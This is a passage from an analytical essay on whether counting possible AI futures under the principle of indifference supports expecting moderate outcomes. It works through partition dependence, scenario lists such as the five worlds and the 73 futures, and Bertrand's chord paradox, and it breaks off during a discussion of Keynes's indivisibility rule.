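# Can counting possible futures justify a prior that AI outcomes will be moderate?

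## The claim that most AI futures are moderate

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often take one of two extreme forms. In one, AI systems more capable than people escape human control and humanity dies out. In the other, such systems end disease and poverty and make possible a civilisation far better than any so far. The counting argument for moderate outcomes is a reason to doubt both. Extinction requires everyone to die, and utopia requires nearly everything to go right, but the futures in between can combine successes and failures in any number of ways. One has mass unemployment and cheap medicine, another a strong economy and a weak democracy. Because there are so many more moderate futures than extreme ones, the argument goes, someone who cannot tell which future is coming should expect a moderate one.

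Part of the attraction is that the argument is cheap. It yields a forecast without any theory of how AI systems work or of what governments will do about them. Set out in full, it runs:

1. There is a set of possible AI futures.
2. More of these futures are moderate than extreme.
3. Nothing known favours one future over another.
4. So each future gets equal probability.
5. So a moderate outcome is probable.

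Whether the conclusion follows depends on what "future", "more" and "moderate" mean, and ordinary speech leaves all of them vague.

### The probability terms

The "futures" in these steps have to be detailed futures, meaning fully specified ways that events could go. People usually forecast outcome classes instead, which are groups of detailed futures under one label, such as "moderate" or "extinction". A set of classes forms a partition when every detailed future belongs to exactly one class.

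A six-sided die has the same structure. Its faces represent detailed futures, and "even" is an outcome class with three members. "Even" and "odd" form a partition, but "even" and "less than four" do not, because 2 belongs to both classes and 5 belongs to neither.

A prior is the set of probabilities someone holds before considering a given body of evidence. Before a die is rolled, most people give each face a probability of 1/6. If a friend then sees the result and reports an odd number, the probability of a one rises from that prior of 1/6 to 1/3. A counting argument about AI can supply only a prior, and anyone who accepts that prior still has to revise it in light of evidence about actual AI systems and the people building them.

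The usual reason for giving each face of a die a probability of 1/6 is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when nothing favours one over another. The economist John Maynard Keynes coined the name in 1921 but was critical of the principle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002). In 1814, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had already defined the probability of an event as the number of cases favourable to it divided by the number of all possible cases, provided the cases were "equally possible". By this definition, the probability of rolling an even number on a die is 3/6.

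Steps 4 and 5 apply the same arithmetic to AI. Suppose there are N detailed futures and M of them are moderate. Indifference gives each one a probability of 1/N, and the probability of a class is the sum of the probabilities of its members, so

P(moderate) = M × 1/N = M/N.

If 51 of every 100 possible futures are moderate, the formula gives a moderate outcome a 51% chance, which is barely a forecast. A confident prediction requires moderate futures to outnumber extreme ones many times over, and people who find the argument convincing presumably have that in mind.

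Counting breaks down when there are infinitely many possibilities, and futures differ in quantities, such as dates and temperatures, that can vary by any amount however small. Consider the spot on the table where the die comes to rest. The left half of the table contains infinitely many spots, and so does the left tenth, so a count cannot show that the half is bigger. Area can. Area is an example of a measure, a rule that assigns a size to every set of possibilities and so replaces the simple count. With a measure μ that gives the whole set a finite size, the formula becomes

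P(moderate) = μ(moderate futures) / μ(all futures),

and "more" in step 2 now means "larger according to μ". For tables there is an obvious choice of μ. For futures there is not. In its strongest form, then, the argument is about detailed futures and not about labels, it names its measure, and it claims no more than a prior.

### Three meanings of "moderate"

A moderate outcome is far from both the best and the worst on a stated scale, and people use the word with at least three scales in mind. Some mean that the future will be middling in value. Others mean that life will stay close to what it is now, with similar jobs, families and states. Still others mean partial survival, where many people die but not all, or partial control, where humans keep some say in how the world runs but not the final say.

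A future can be extremely far from present life and still be middling in value. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the long-run future, describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that does not harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, and Earth is an unspoilt natural paradise. The essay defines value through gambles, with near-term extinction at zero. A future is worth half as much as a near-best one if a guarantee of it is exactly as good as a coin flip between the near-best future and extinction. On an easygoing liberal view, the common-sense utopia scores at least half. But a moral flaw that its inhabitants do not notice, such as a wrong decision about the rights of digital minds, could remove a significant fraction of its value and leave it middling.

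The common-sense utopia could also score much lower. Forethought point out that if value grows with the size of a civilisation, people who never leave the solar system might achieve less than a billionth of the value open to a civilisation that fills a galaxy. On that view, the common-sense utopia scores close to extinction, although the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* stresses that such a "near-zero" world would still be far better than today's. The same future can therefore rank near the top, in the middle or near the bottom of the scale, depending on the moral theory behind it.

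Ozy Brennan's *Blahtopias* (2026) describes less cheerful futures that also combine middling value with a break from present life. These worlds are not horrible but "just kind of blah". People freed from work spend their days on addictive video feeds, or on status games like those of the courtiers at Versailles, who filed lawsuits over ceremonial headgear. Nobody is tortured and some people have a nice time, but little of what people do is worthwhile.

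Survival and control need separate scales. An outcome in which four billion people die is about halfway along a scale of survival, but it would be the worst disaster in history. Everyone might also live while control goes almost entirely to machines. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a thread on the web forum LessWrong, describes such a case, in which AI systems far beyond human ability are slightly humane but unwilling to give up meaningful resources for humanity's sake. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *My AI Opinions*, estimates the two dangers separately. He gives a 20% chance that the first AIs too powerful for humans to stop will want to eliminate the human population and, if they do not eliminate it, a 30% chance that human potential ends up permanently curtailed in some other way. A forecaster who counts the curtailed futures as "moderate" because people survive in them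 will report a much higher probability of a moderate outcome than one who counts them as "catastrophe".

A count on one scale therefore does not justify a forecast on another. Even if futures of middling value are the most numerous, it does not follow that children born now will have careers like their parents', though that is roughly how "AI will turn out moderate" sounds in conversation.

### Who makes the argument

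People rarely write this argument out and mostly make it in passing, in conversation or comment threads. It has no standard statement, and the closest to an explicit version is a critic's reconstruction of someone else's essay.

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) writes that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of AI, just as nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil-fuel era foresaw what would come of them. He thinks the right response to predictions of existential risk (the risk of extinction or an equally permanent disaster) is "radical agnosticism", under which "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely". He considers existential risk from AI a distant possibility, just like every other future one might imagine.

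Alexander's reply, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, offers three guesses at the reasoning behind this. One is that there are, say, 100 different possibilities and dying is only one of them, so the chance of dying is 1%. Alexander tests this reasoning by imagining an alien starship approaching Earth. The aliens might want to share their technology, study us, or buy uranium and leave. They might be missionaries, or long dead. With dozens more entries, "the aliens kill all humans" is one possibility in a hundred, and someone with a better imagination could list enough others to push it below half a percent. Alexander objects that the possibilities are not equally specific or equally likely. "The aliens want to study us" covers much more than a story about a religion that requires them to hand out gingerbread cookies once every 555 galactic years.

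That objection succeeds against the reconstruction. The items on the starship list are classes of outcomes that differ greatly in size, and there is no reason to treat them as equally likely. Cowen's premise is true of detailed futures, since any fully specified course of events is improbable. But extinction is a class of futures, and a class can be probable even when each of its members is improbable, just as a die has a 1/2 chance of landing on an even number when each face has a 1/6 chance. Cowen may not have meant to count futures, though. In the same passage, he also suggests that destruction is easier to describe than a complicated success, so people who argue about AI for long enough talk themselves into pessimism. He forecasts that AI will disrupt most people's lives, with the good considerably outweighing the bad, so he did not predict a moderate future in the sense of one close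 to present life.

A purer counting argument appears, as a parody, in the comments on another LessWrong post, *I believe some AI doomers are overconfident*. One commenter had proposed giving survival a 50/50 chance because "all bets are off" once transformative AI arrives. A second replied that, by the same logic, the number of humans alive afterwards should be equally likely to take any value from 0 to N, where N is the population of an intergalactic civilisation, which makes extinction almost impossible. Taken at face value, this argument favours a moderate population, with an 80% chance that the number falls between a tenth and nine-tenths of N. The second commenter called it a bad argument and could not see how its structure differed from that of the 50/50 claim.

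The post above those comments argues from unpredictability. Its author, a mathematics teacher, considers anyone who puts the chance of doom above 50% overconfident, because the case for doom has so many links and each could fail. *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go* answers a common argument of this type, that people predict new technology too badly to justify a high estimate of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans across the board). It replies that uncertainty favours a good outcome only where success is the default. Aviation is safe by default after decades of engineering, so an accident takes several failures at once. A new computer program usually crashes on its first run, and a programmer who is unsure how it works has no reason to expect better. Neither side in that exchange counts futures, and the reply does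 not address the counting argument.

### Ignoring the best and worst cases

A related rule of thumb is that forecasters should mostly ignore the best and worst outcomes of a crisis. *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, a post that draws lessons for AI from the COVID-19 pandemic, states it as "The median outcome is usually what will happen." The post applies the rule to a gradual arrival of powerful AI, setting aside scenarios in which an AI takes control within hours or weeks. It concludes that a purely positive outcome, a successful ban on AGI, and fears of extinction all deserve less weight.

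A commenter replied by asking what happens if the median outcome and the worst outcome are the same, because humanity dies in both. The median has half the probability on the worse side and half on the better, so finding it requires first assigning a probability to every outcome. The commenter gave two sets of numbers. In the first, there is a 1% chance of utopia, 48% of a good world with partly aligned AI (AI that partly shares human aims), 1% of never building AGI, 49% of a bad world with partly unaligned AI, and 1% of everyone dying. The median then falls on the border between the bad world and the better outcomes. In the second, utopia, a permanent ban and a survivable dystopia have 1% each, and an AI that kills everyone or does something worse has 97%, so the median is death. The advice to expect the median doesn't help determine which set of numbers is right, though the commenter thought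 the truth was much closer to the second.

The rule can also fail when the median is moderate. If extinction has a probability of 45%, a middling future 10% and near-utopia 45%, the median outcome is the middling one, but it has a 90% chance of not happening. "Usually" is justified only if the probability is already concentrated in the middle, which is the claim in dispute.

### People who give causes

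Many people expect a moderate future for reasons other than counting possible futures. *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction* rejects a forecast with one peak near zero value and another near the maximum, on the grounds that AI progress will be gradual, its abilities will be uneven, and many parties will compromise. Quartz made a case for "the boring middle" based on the work of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton researchers who regard AI as a normal technology that societies will absorb over decades, as they absorbed electricity. Evidence can bear on these claims, and they don't depend on the counting argument. They also conflict with step 3, because anyone who offers a cause for moderation thinks that something known does favour some futures over others.

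### Why entropy comes to mind, and which steps are in dispute

The counting argument gets some of its plausibility from an analogy with physics. Air fills a room instead of gathering in one corner because its molecules have vastly more spread-out arrangements than bunched-up ones. Ludwig Boltzmann's definition of entropy tracks how many arrangements share a given large-scale condition. If moderate futures are compared to spread-out arrangements, a forecast about AI seems to have the support of one of the most reliable laws in science. Physicists, however, have a standard measure for arrangements of molecules and long experience of its success.

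Hardly anyone disputes step 1, that there is a set of possible futures, although the starship list shows how much depends on describing them all at the same level of detail. Step 5 is arithmetic, so the disagreements are about steps 2 to 4.

Whether moderate futures outnumber extreme ones (step 2) depends on the scale used. Globaia's *How It Could Go* plots 26 ways that humans and AI might coexist on two axes, human control and wellbeing, and its commentary notes that most of them involve surrendering control. The list reflects the interests of whoever drew it up, so it is weak evidence about futures in general, but it shows that a sincere attempt to list possibilities need not put most of them in the middle of every scale. Forethought agree that the top of the value scale is narrow, but most futures might lie near the bottom rather than in the middle. Pessimists also use the same form of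 argument to reach the opposite conclusion. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general template (a space contains many more Xs than Ys, so without a strong reason to expect Ys, expect Xs) and shows how it predicts doom when the space consists of the goals an AI might have and only a tiny fraction of them are compatible with human survival.

Step 3, that nothing known favours one future over another, is the hardest to believe. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are everywhere because designers aimed at flight. Similarly, very few possible genomes produce wings, yet natural selection produced them more than once without a designer. The paper uses the aircraft example to argue that a mostly great future isn't necessarily very unlikely just because few possible futures are mostly great. For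 the same reason, the fact that most possible futures are moderate doesn't show that a moderate outcome is probable, since people, companies and perhaps AI systems will be pushing towards particular outcomes.

Step 4 has a problem even if step 3 is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two situations in which indifference might apply. In the first, there is no evidence about the alternatives. It is doubtful that this ever happens outside artificial examples, since people know a good deal even about coin tossing. In the second, there is evidence but it is evenly balanced, and the most obvious meaning of "evenly balanced" is that each alternative is equally probable given the evidence. So someone who defends equal weights for AI futures by saying the evidence is balanced has assumed the equal probabilities that step 4 was supposed to establish.

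## How the count changes with the way futures are divided

Suppose someone accepts step 4 anyway and gives every item on a list of futures the same probability. The result then depends on the list. If n outcome classes form a partition and k of them are moderate on some stated scale,

P(moderate) = k/n.

Nobody can write out detailed futures one by one, so the items on any real list of AI futures are classes, and whoever writes the list decides how finely to cut them. Cutting one moderate class into m smaller ones raises the result to

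P(moderate) = (k + m − 1)/(n + m − 1),

while cutting one extreme class into m smaller ones lowers it to k/(n + m − 1). The world is the same before and after. With enough cuts on one side, the writer of the list can bring the result as close to 1 or to 0 as they like. The term for this sensitivity is partition dependence.

Even for a coin, the probabilities depend on which outcomes are counted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a list of the ways a coin could land should presumably include its edge, and equal weights would then give heads a probability of 1/3. Nobody believes that, because everyone has seen coins land. In *Problems for Probability*, the philosopher of science John Norton explains that dice cause little trouble because their makers cut them as perfect cubes and players roll them vigorously, so the physical set-up determines the probabilities. AI futures have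 no comparable set-up to determine theirs.

### From two outcomes to five

The shortest list of futures has two classes, survival and extinction, and equal weights give each a probability of 1/2. This list has no moderate class, but someone can add one by dividing survival according to whether nearly everyone lives or a large part of humanity dies. Extinction, partial survival and near-complete survival then get 1/3 each. Partial survival is the moderate outcome on the scale of survival, and adding it has lowered the probability of extinction from 1/2 to 1/3, although nobody has learned anything new about AI. A pessimist can return extinction to 1/2 by dividing it into deliberate killing and death as a side effect, since two of the four classes are then extinction.

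The computer scientists Aaronson and Barak give a longer list in *Five Worlds of AI*. In AI-Fizzle, progress stalls and AI ends up like nuclear power, with most of its promise unrealised. In Futurama, AI changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did but remains a tool, and people benefit on the whole. AI-Dystopia is based on similar technical assumptions, but it ends in mass surveillance, lost jobs and a tiny rich elite. In Singularia, AIs act like benevolent gods, and in Paperclipalypse they wipe out humanity. If "moderate" means that civilisation stays recognisably close to what it is now, the first three worlds qualify, so the moderate share is 3/5.

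Small differences in classification change that figure. Aaronson and Barak point out that some people might call a future Futurama while others call the same future AI-Dystopia. Treating the two as one world leaves two moderate worlds out of four. In the comments, John Preskill asked about the world in which everyone becomes a cyborg. Aaronson replied that "Cyborgia" was probably part of Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one sees cyborg life as heaven, hell or neither, so the total stayed at five. A separate entry for cyborgs would have made the result 3/6 or 4/6, depending on whether their lives count as moderate. If worlds are instead ranked by value, with today's world as the midpoint, perhaps only AI-Fizzle is moderate, which gives 1/5.

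Aaronson and Barak would not endorse any of these sums. They assign no probabilities and chose to concentrate on extreme cases. They based their worlds on a 1995 essay by Russell Impagliazzo about five ways that some central questions in the theory of computation might turn out. Impagliazzo's worlds matched mathematical conjectures that exclude one another, but Aaronson and Barak's can mix, and humanity could move from one to another over time. The AI worlds do not form a partition, so strictly speaking k/n does not apply to them.

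### Published lists of AI futures

A longer list might be less sensitive to decisions like these. *60+ Possible Futures*, which its compiler extended with suggestions from readers, has 73 entries under eight headings. The entries range from a treaty that caps computing power to an AI that takes revenge by torturing billions of copies of people.

If "moderate" means close to present life, the obvious moderate group is the 23 of 73 entries (about 32%) under a heading that describes things as "somewhat normal". The heading is generous, since it covers a small group that uses AI to rule the world, an AI that keeps some humans alive as a zoo would, and an AI that proclaims itself a kind of Messiah. A looser reading adds the 19 entries in which humanity survives without ever building AGI, raising the moderate share to 42 of 73, or 58%. But those 19 include a surveillance state that records every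 keystroke and a catastrophe that destroys most human knowledge.

The list also has several levels, and equal weights can be assigned at any of them. It first separates futures with AGI from futures without it. It then divides the AGI futures into those in which humanity dies and those in which it survives, and divides the survival futures into three categories, one of them "somewhat normal".

| Where the equal weights go | "Somewhat normal" | Human extinction |
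|---|---|---|
| To each of the 73 entries | 31.5% | 15.1% |
| To each of the 8 headings | 12.5% | 25.0% |
| To each branch, level by level | 8.3% | 37.5% |

In the last row, half the probability goes to futures with AGI. Half of that goes to survival, and a third of survival's share goes to the "somewhat normal" heading, or 1/12 of the total. Extinction includes the three entries in which humanity dies out from another cause before building AGI. Depending on how the futures are divided, the same document makes "somewhat normal" futures either twice as probable as extinction or less than a quarter as probable.

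The compiler's stated rule was to add any suggestion that did not substantially overlap with an existing entry and that seemed at least 0.01% likely. Under equal weights, even an entry judged only 0.01% likely gets a probability of 1.4%. All three additions credited to readers went under "somewhat normal" and raised its share from 20/70 to 23/73. One of these readers had proposed that a small group might align the first very powerful AGI to its own interests and then either rule the world or kill everyone else. The compiler added the first outcome and left out the second as too unlikely. Another reader proposed an AI that withdraws into physics beyond human comprehension, which the compiler at first considered too close to an existing entry but later added. These editorial decisions are sensible, but under equal weights each of them changes the forecast.

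A third reader gave likelihoods for the list and rated one entry, superintelligent personal assistants for everyone, close to 100% certain. The reader rated four more "borderline certain", including brain implants that make people steadily more intelligent and an economy of uploaded brains. If the list were a partition, at most one entry could be nearly certain. But the 73 entries overlap, as the five worlds do, so several could happen in the same future and the reader's ratings may be consistent.

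*Possible Futures* (Borretti, 2026) maps ten end points and comes closer to a partition because it sorts most futures by asking questions. One route from the present leads to a disaster in which AI follows its operator's orders, another to a ban on superintelligence, and the third to the question of whether AI becomes massively better than humans at almost all cognitive tasks. Five further questions, on topics such as alignment and job automation, separate the remaining end points. Only one of the ten, "the mundane future", stays close to present life. In that future, AI complements human labour, some jobs disappear and most people are fine.

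With equal weights on end points, the mundane future gets 1/10, and the three end points without superintelligence get 3/10 together. If the equal weights go to the branches at each fork, those figures become 1/12 and 1/2. The probability of extinction, which covers the misuse disaster and the familiar case of an AI indifferent to humans, rises from 2/10 to 3/8. Most of that comes from misuse, which gets 1/3 because Borretti attached it directly to the present instead of placing it behind another question. (The 1/12 and 3/8 happen to match the last row of the table above. Both lists produce them by multiplying a few halves, thirds and quarters, so the match is no evidence that either is right.)

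One of Borretti's end points can also include very different outcomes. In "The Singleton", one AI with an impersonal system of values rules over everyone. It might do nothing except prevent the creation of dangerous rivals, or its values might turn out to be incompatible with human life, so this single entry covers both human survival and extinction.

Other lists add to the spread:

- The *Singularity Possibilities Map*, an interactive website, sorts 28 scenarios into 13 families. Futures in which AI reaches a plateau are one family of the 13 (8%) but four of the 28 scenarios (14%).
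- Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarises twelve futures from Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. In three of them humanity comes to an end. None resembles present life, so on that scale the moderate share is zero.
- Globaia's 26 futures sit on continuous axes, so the number of moderate ones depends on where a reader draws the boundaries. Viewers can also add eight routes to an AI takeover. If k of the original 26 are moderate and no takeover is, the share falls from k/26 to k/34, a drop of almost a quarter for any k above zero.

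People who write such lists have good reasons for their choices, but they seldom choose scenarios by probability. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five scenarios that range from a new AI winter, in which progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion. The centre chose them partly as "thought-provoking, diverse jumping-off points" for planning. Planners want cases that differ from one another, so an unlikely case belongs on the list as much as a likely one. Anyone who then gives the scenarios equal weight is treating the variety of the list as evidence about what will happen.

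A defender of counting can reply that these lists are badly made, and that anyone who counts should first divide futures into classes of the same size. That demand is right, but it is difficult to meet because "the same size" can be defined in more than one way.

### Counting survivors

If we count people instead of scenarios, nobody has to choose which scenarios to list. In the LessWrong exchange about 50/50 odds on human survival, the first commenter divided the future into two classes, and the second divided it by the number of people left alive. If the maximum is today's population of about 8 billion, instead of an intergalactic one, there are 8 billion and one possible totals, including zero, and equal weights give extinction a probability of about 1 in 8 billion.

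The same reply had a second version, in which each person separately has a 50/50 chance of living. A world of three people shows how the versions differ. There are eight possible lists of who lives and who dies. One list has no survivors, three have one survivor, three have two, and one has all three. Equal weights on the eight lists give extinction a probability of 1/8. Equal weights on the four possible numbers of survivors give it 1/4, and equal weights on "survival" and "extinction" give it 1/2. The moderate result on this scale, survival of one or two people, has a probability of 3/4 if the lists are weighted equally and 1/2 if the numbers of survivors are.

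The gap becomes much larger with 8 billion people. If each person's survival is a separate coin toss, the expected number of survivors is 4 billion, with a standard deviation of only about 45,000. Someone who claims to know nothing about what AI will do would then be practically certain that between 2 and 6 billion people live. They would put the probability of extinction at 1/2 multiplied by itself 8 billion times, a decimal with about 2.4 billion zeros before its first nonzero digit.

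The reply was only meant as a criticism of the 50/50 claim, and it succeeds as one. The first commenter conceded that the choice of prior matters, then argued that an AI that kills only a fraction of humanity makes little sense because major forces have wiped out whole species before, though a calamity might also leave pockets of survivors. Those are claims about causes, and someone who relies on them is no longer spreading probability equally for lack of information. The second commenter advised reasoning normally with very wide confidence intervals, rather than anchoring on 50% just because something will either happen or not.

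The coin-toss version also assumes that each person's survival is independent of everyone else's. In *Indifference*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen separates two rules that people have used when they lack information. One spreads probability uniformly over the possibilities. The other treats events as independent, so that learning about one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. Both rules apply only "in the absence of reasons to the contrary". There is an obvious reason not to treat survival as independent, since an AI that killed half of humanity would probably be a serious danger to the other half.

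### Cubes and logarithms

On a continuous scale, probability has to be assigned to intervals, and treating equal intervals as equally probable gives different answers depending on the quantity measured. Van Fraassen illustrates this with a factory that makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. If every length up to 2 cm is equally probable, the probability that the next cube has an edge of at most 1 cm is 1/2. But the cubes could just as well be described by the area of a face, which goes up to 4 cm², or by volume, which goes up to 8 cm³. A cube with an edge of 1 cm has a face of 1 cm² and a volume of 1 cm³, so equal probability for every area gives 1/4, and equal probability for every volume gives 1/8.

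The three answers contradict one another even though they concern the same cubes. Van Fraassen finds this especially damaging because the appeal of equal weights comes from symmetry, the idea that essentially identical problems must have identical solutions. Schwarz, in *Simplicity and indifference*, uses the factory to make the related point that the hard part of applying the principle of indifference is saying in which respect propositions must be similar to get equal probability. Joseph Bertrand published paradoxes of this kind in the nineteenth century, the best known about chords of a circle.

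The general rule involves densities. A density f(x) is the probability per unit of x, so the probability of a small interval is its density multiplied by its width. If y is another description of the same quantity, and y always rises or always falls as x rises, the densities satisfy

f_Y(y) = f_X(x) × |dx/dy|.

The last factor corrects for stretching, because equal steps in volume are not equal steps in length. A person who is neutral about one, and so spreads probability evenly over it, therefore can't be neutral about the other. For the cubes, a uniform density of 1/2 per centimetre of length L becomes a density of 1/(6V^(2/3)) for the volume V, which is far higher for small cubes. Conversely, a uniform density of 1/8 per cubic centimetre becomes 3L²/8 for the length, which favours large cubes.

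The same formula applies to survivors. Let "moderate" on the scale of survival mean that between 2 and 6 billion people live. On a linear scale from 0 to 8 billion, this range covers 4 of the 8 billion and gets a probability of 50%. But people often compare disasters by factors of ten, and on a logarithmic scale each tenfold step gets the same probability. With a scale from 1 survivor to 8 billion,

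P(2 to 6 billion) = ln(6/2) / ln(8,000,000,000) ≈ 1.10/22.8 ≈ 4.8%.

On the logarithmic scale, the probability of fewer than a million survivors rises to about 61%, from about 0.01% on the linear scale. By the formula, a uniform density for the logarithm becomes 1/(22.8x) for the number of survivors x, which is a thousand times higher at one million than at one billion. Zero has no logarithm, so this scale excludes extinction, and its probability has to be assigned separately.

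Taking the logarithm of the number of deaths is just as natural. If 2 to 6 billion of 8 billion people survive, then 2 to 6 billion die, so the moderate range still gets 4.8%. But now the 61% goes to outcomes with fewer than a million deaths. So someone with no information about AI can conclude that almost everyone will probably die, or that almost everyone will probably live, depending on whether they count survivors or deaths.

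Changing the scale does not always change the conclusion. Van Fraassen describes two eighteenth-century calculations about the planets, whose orbits all lie in nearly the same plane. Daniel Bernoulli noted that the six known planets orbit within 7.5° of the sun's equator, a twelfth of the possible 90°, and put the probability of this happening by chance at (1/12)⁶, about 3 in 10 million. Buffon compared the orbits with one another, took 180° as the maximum because direction mattered, and treated one planet as fixed, which gave (1/24)⁵, about 1 in 8 million. Despite dividing the possibilities differently, both could conclude that chance was a poor explanation. A counting argument for moderate AI outcomes would be much stronger if every reasonable division gave those outcomes a high probability. In the survivor example, however, switching between two ordinary scales changes the result from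 50% to below 5%.

### Cowen's distant possibilities

Cowen argues that existential risk is a distant possibility because every specific AI future is. The strength of this argument also depends on how the possible futures are partitioned. His historical premise is hard to dispute, since nobody in Gutenberg's day could have predicted that the printing press would help to bring about the scientific revolution and also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. The problem is that he puts the risk from AGI "on a par with" the other distant possibilities, which makes it one item on a list whose other items he does not name.

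If the list of 73 futures stands in for all possible futures and each entry gets equal weight, each has a probability of 1.4%, so every specific scenario is unlikely. Extinction still gets 15%, because eleven of the entries end in it. Extinction is as improbable as any other entry only if it is counted as a single entry among narrow ones, such as an AI trained only on scientific papers. If the other entries are as broad as extinction, there can be only a few of them, and they cannot all be unlikely. Cowen's forecast of more good than bad is also a broad class made up entirely of distant possibilities, but he does not consider it less likely for that reason.

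One argument in Cowen's essay doesn't require dividing up the possible futures. He imagines a reader asking whether anyone would board a plane with radical uncertainty about its landing. He answers that the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending in any case, so staying on the ground is not an option. This is an argument for going ahead with AI despite the risk. Even if it works, it doesn't show that the risk is small.

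Alexander's reply, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, is named for the inference that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander considers two readings of Cowen's argument besides the one on which extinction is one possibility in a hundred. On the first, Cowen relies on a low base rate for things that kill humanity. That rate could be about 0%, based on about a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture, none of which wiped out humanity, or about 100%, based on about a dozen intelligent species that were wiped out by a more intelligent successor. Choosing between these rates is another decision about how to divide up cases, this time past events instead of possible futures. On the second reading, anything unproven has a probability of zero. Alexander compares this to the early days of COVID-19, when doctors took the absence of studies on human-to-human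 spread as a reason to relax.

But Alexander also relies on a partition. He writes that someone with total uncertainty about a statement should give it 50%, and his example is the nonsense question "are bloxors greeblic?" This rule divides the possibilities into two, true and false. Suppose there are three mutually exclusive statements: everyone dies, many people die, and nearly everyone lives. Someone with total uncertainty about each would have to give all three 50%, but the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes cannot add up to more than 100%. Norton (2008) argues in *Ignorance and Indifference* that a person in complete ignorance has the same degree of belief in an outcome as in each of its separate parts. The probability of an outcome must equal the sum of the probabilities of those parts, so a probability distribution cannot represent complete ignorance.

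This is less of a problem for Alexander than for Cowen. Nobody knows anything about bloxors, so there is no other way to divide the question, whereas people can name dozens of alternatives to human extinction. Alexander also doesn't use the rule to get his own estimate, which was 33% at the time. He attributes that number to long thought about the question. He uses the rule mainly to shift the burden of proof, saying that anyone who gives a different number has to present a specific case. His main objection to the hundred-item list, that its items are neither equally specific nor equally likely, doesn't need the rule. But the cubes show that equal specificity would not be enough by itself, because two intervals of the same length are equally specific about a cube's edge but not about its volume.

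A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk* argued that if people really were radically uncertain about how safe AI is, the optimists would become more pessimistic and the pessimists more optimistic. That seems right, and it counts against any confident forecast, including one of moderation. But where the two camps should meet still depends on the list of possible futures. They would meet at a 50% chance of extinction if the list has only survival and extinction on it, and at 15% if it has the 73 entries.

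## Attempts to find one correct way of spreading probability

A defender of counting can accept that different lists of possibilities give different answers and still believe that one way of dividing the possibilities is correct. Philosophers and mathematicians have searched for it for more than a century, often using a problem about circles that Joseph Bertrand published in the 1880s. Unlike questions about AI, Bertrand's problem has no vague terms and depends on no unknown facts, so a rule that cannot solve it is unlikely to work for AI futures.

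### Three answers about one circle

Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle so that its corners touch the rim. Then draw a chord, a straight line from one point on the rim to another, at random. How probable is it that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle? If the circle has a radius of 1, each side of the triangle lies 1/2 from the centre, and a chord is longer than a side exactly when it passes closer to the centre than that. Three uniform choices give three answers:

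- **Choose the two ends.** Turn the triangle so that one corner sits at the chord's first end. The corners cut the rim into three equal arcs, and the chord is long only if its second end falls on the arc opposite the first. If all points on the rim are equally probable, the answer is 1/3.
- **Choose the distance from the centre.** The distance can be anything from 0 to 1, and the chord is long if it is below 1/2. If all distances are equally probable, the answer is 1/2.
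- **Choose the midpoint.** The chord is long if its midpoint lies inside a smaller circle of radius 1/2, which has a quarter of the area. If all points in the circle are equally probable, the answer is 1/4.

In *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox*, Sassoli de Bianchi (2026) matches each answer to a physical procedure. Tossing two pebbles onto the circle's rim gives 1/3, throwing a stick across the circle gives 1/2, and tossing one pebble inside it gives 1/4.

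Hayrapetyan (2024), in *Probability and Ambiguity*, holds that the question is not ambiguous and that 1/3 is the only right answer, because the other two methods produce only special chords, at right angles to a radius. But every chord is at right angles to the radius through its midpoint, so the three methods draw from practically the same chords and differ only in how often they produce each one. People's own idea of "random" does not settle which method is right either. Hayrapetyan cites a 1962 experiment in which Oliver Lacey asked 98 people to draw random chords across a circle with a triangle already in it. About 63% of the chords were longer than the triangle's side, a higher share than any of the three methods gives.

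One response is that the principle of indifference was never meant to pick out a single answer. Swanson (2024), in *The Principles of Probability*, gives the principle an exact form within a system of logic. Roughly, if exchanging some names leaves everything known about a problem unchanged, it must leave the probabilities unchanged too. In Bertrand's problem, the only such exchanges are rotations of the circle. The principle therefore requires chords in every direction to be equally probable, but it doesn't restrict the probabilities of their distances from the centre. Swanson proves that every answer from 0 to 1 is consistent with the principle, since midpoints within 1/2 of the centre can be given any total probability as long as it is spread evenly around the circle.

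The same reasoning leaves very little of a counting argument about AI. Suppose a forecaster's ignorance is perfectly symmetrical between the best and the worst futures, so that swapping the two changes nothing the forecaster knows. The principle then gives the best and the worst equal probability, but it does not determine their combined probability, so the probability of everything in between could still be anything from 0 to 1. To narrow that range, the forecaster needs a symmetry that swaps moderate futures with extreme ones, and it is hard to think of one.

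Swanson also shows that a seemingly harmless definition can change the result. If someone knows only that a number c lies between 0 and 1, the principle does not restrict its probabilities. But defining a second number, d = 1 − c, makes the principle require c to be as probable in the lower half as in the upper half. If d is instead defined by swapping the range from 0 to 1/3 with the range from 1/3 to 1, the principle gives each of those ranges a probability of 1/2. Swanson's explanation is that the definition changes the problem, because there are now two unknown numbers and nothing to show which was the original.

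### Indivisible alternatives

Keynes tried to rescue the principle of indifference by limiting where it applies. Under his rule, two alternatives can get equal probability only if neither splits into further alternatives of the same form. This rules out the crudest abuses, such as giving "the book is red" and "the book is not red" a probability of 1/2 each, because "not red" splits into blue, green and other colours, which are alternatives of the same form as red.

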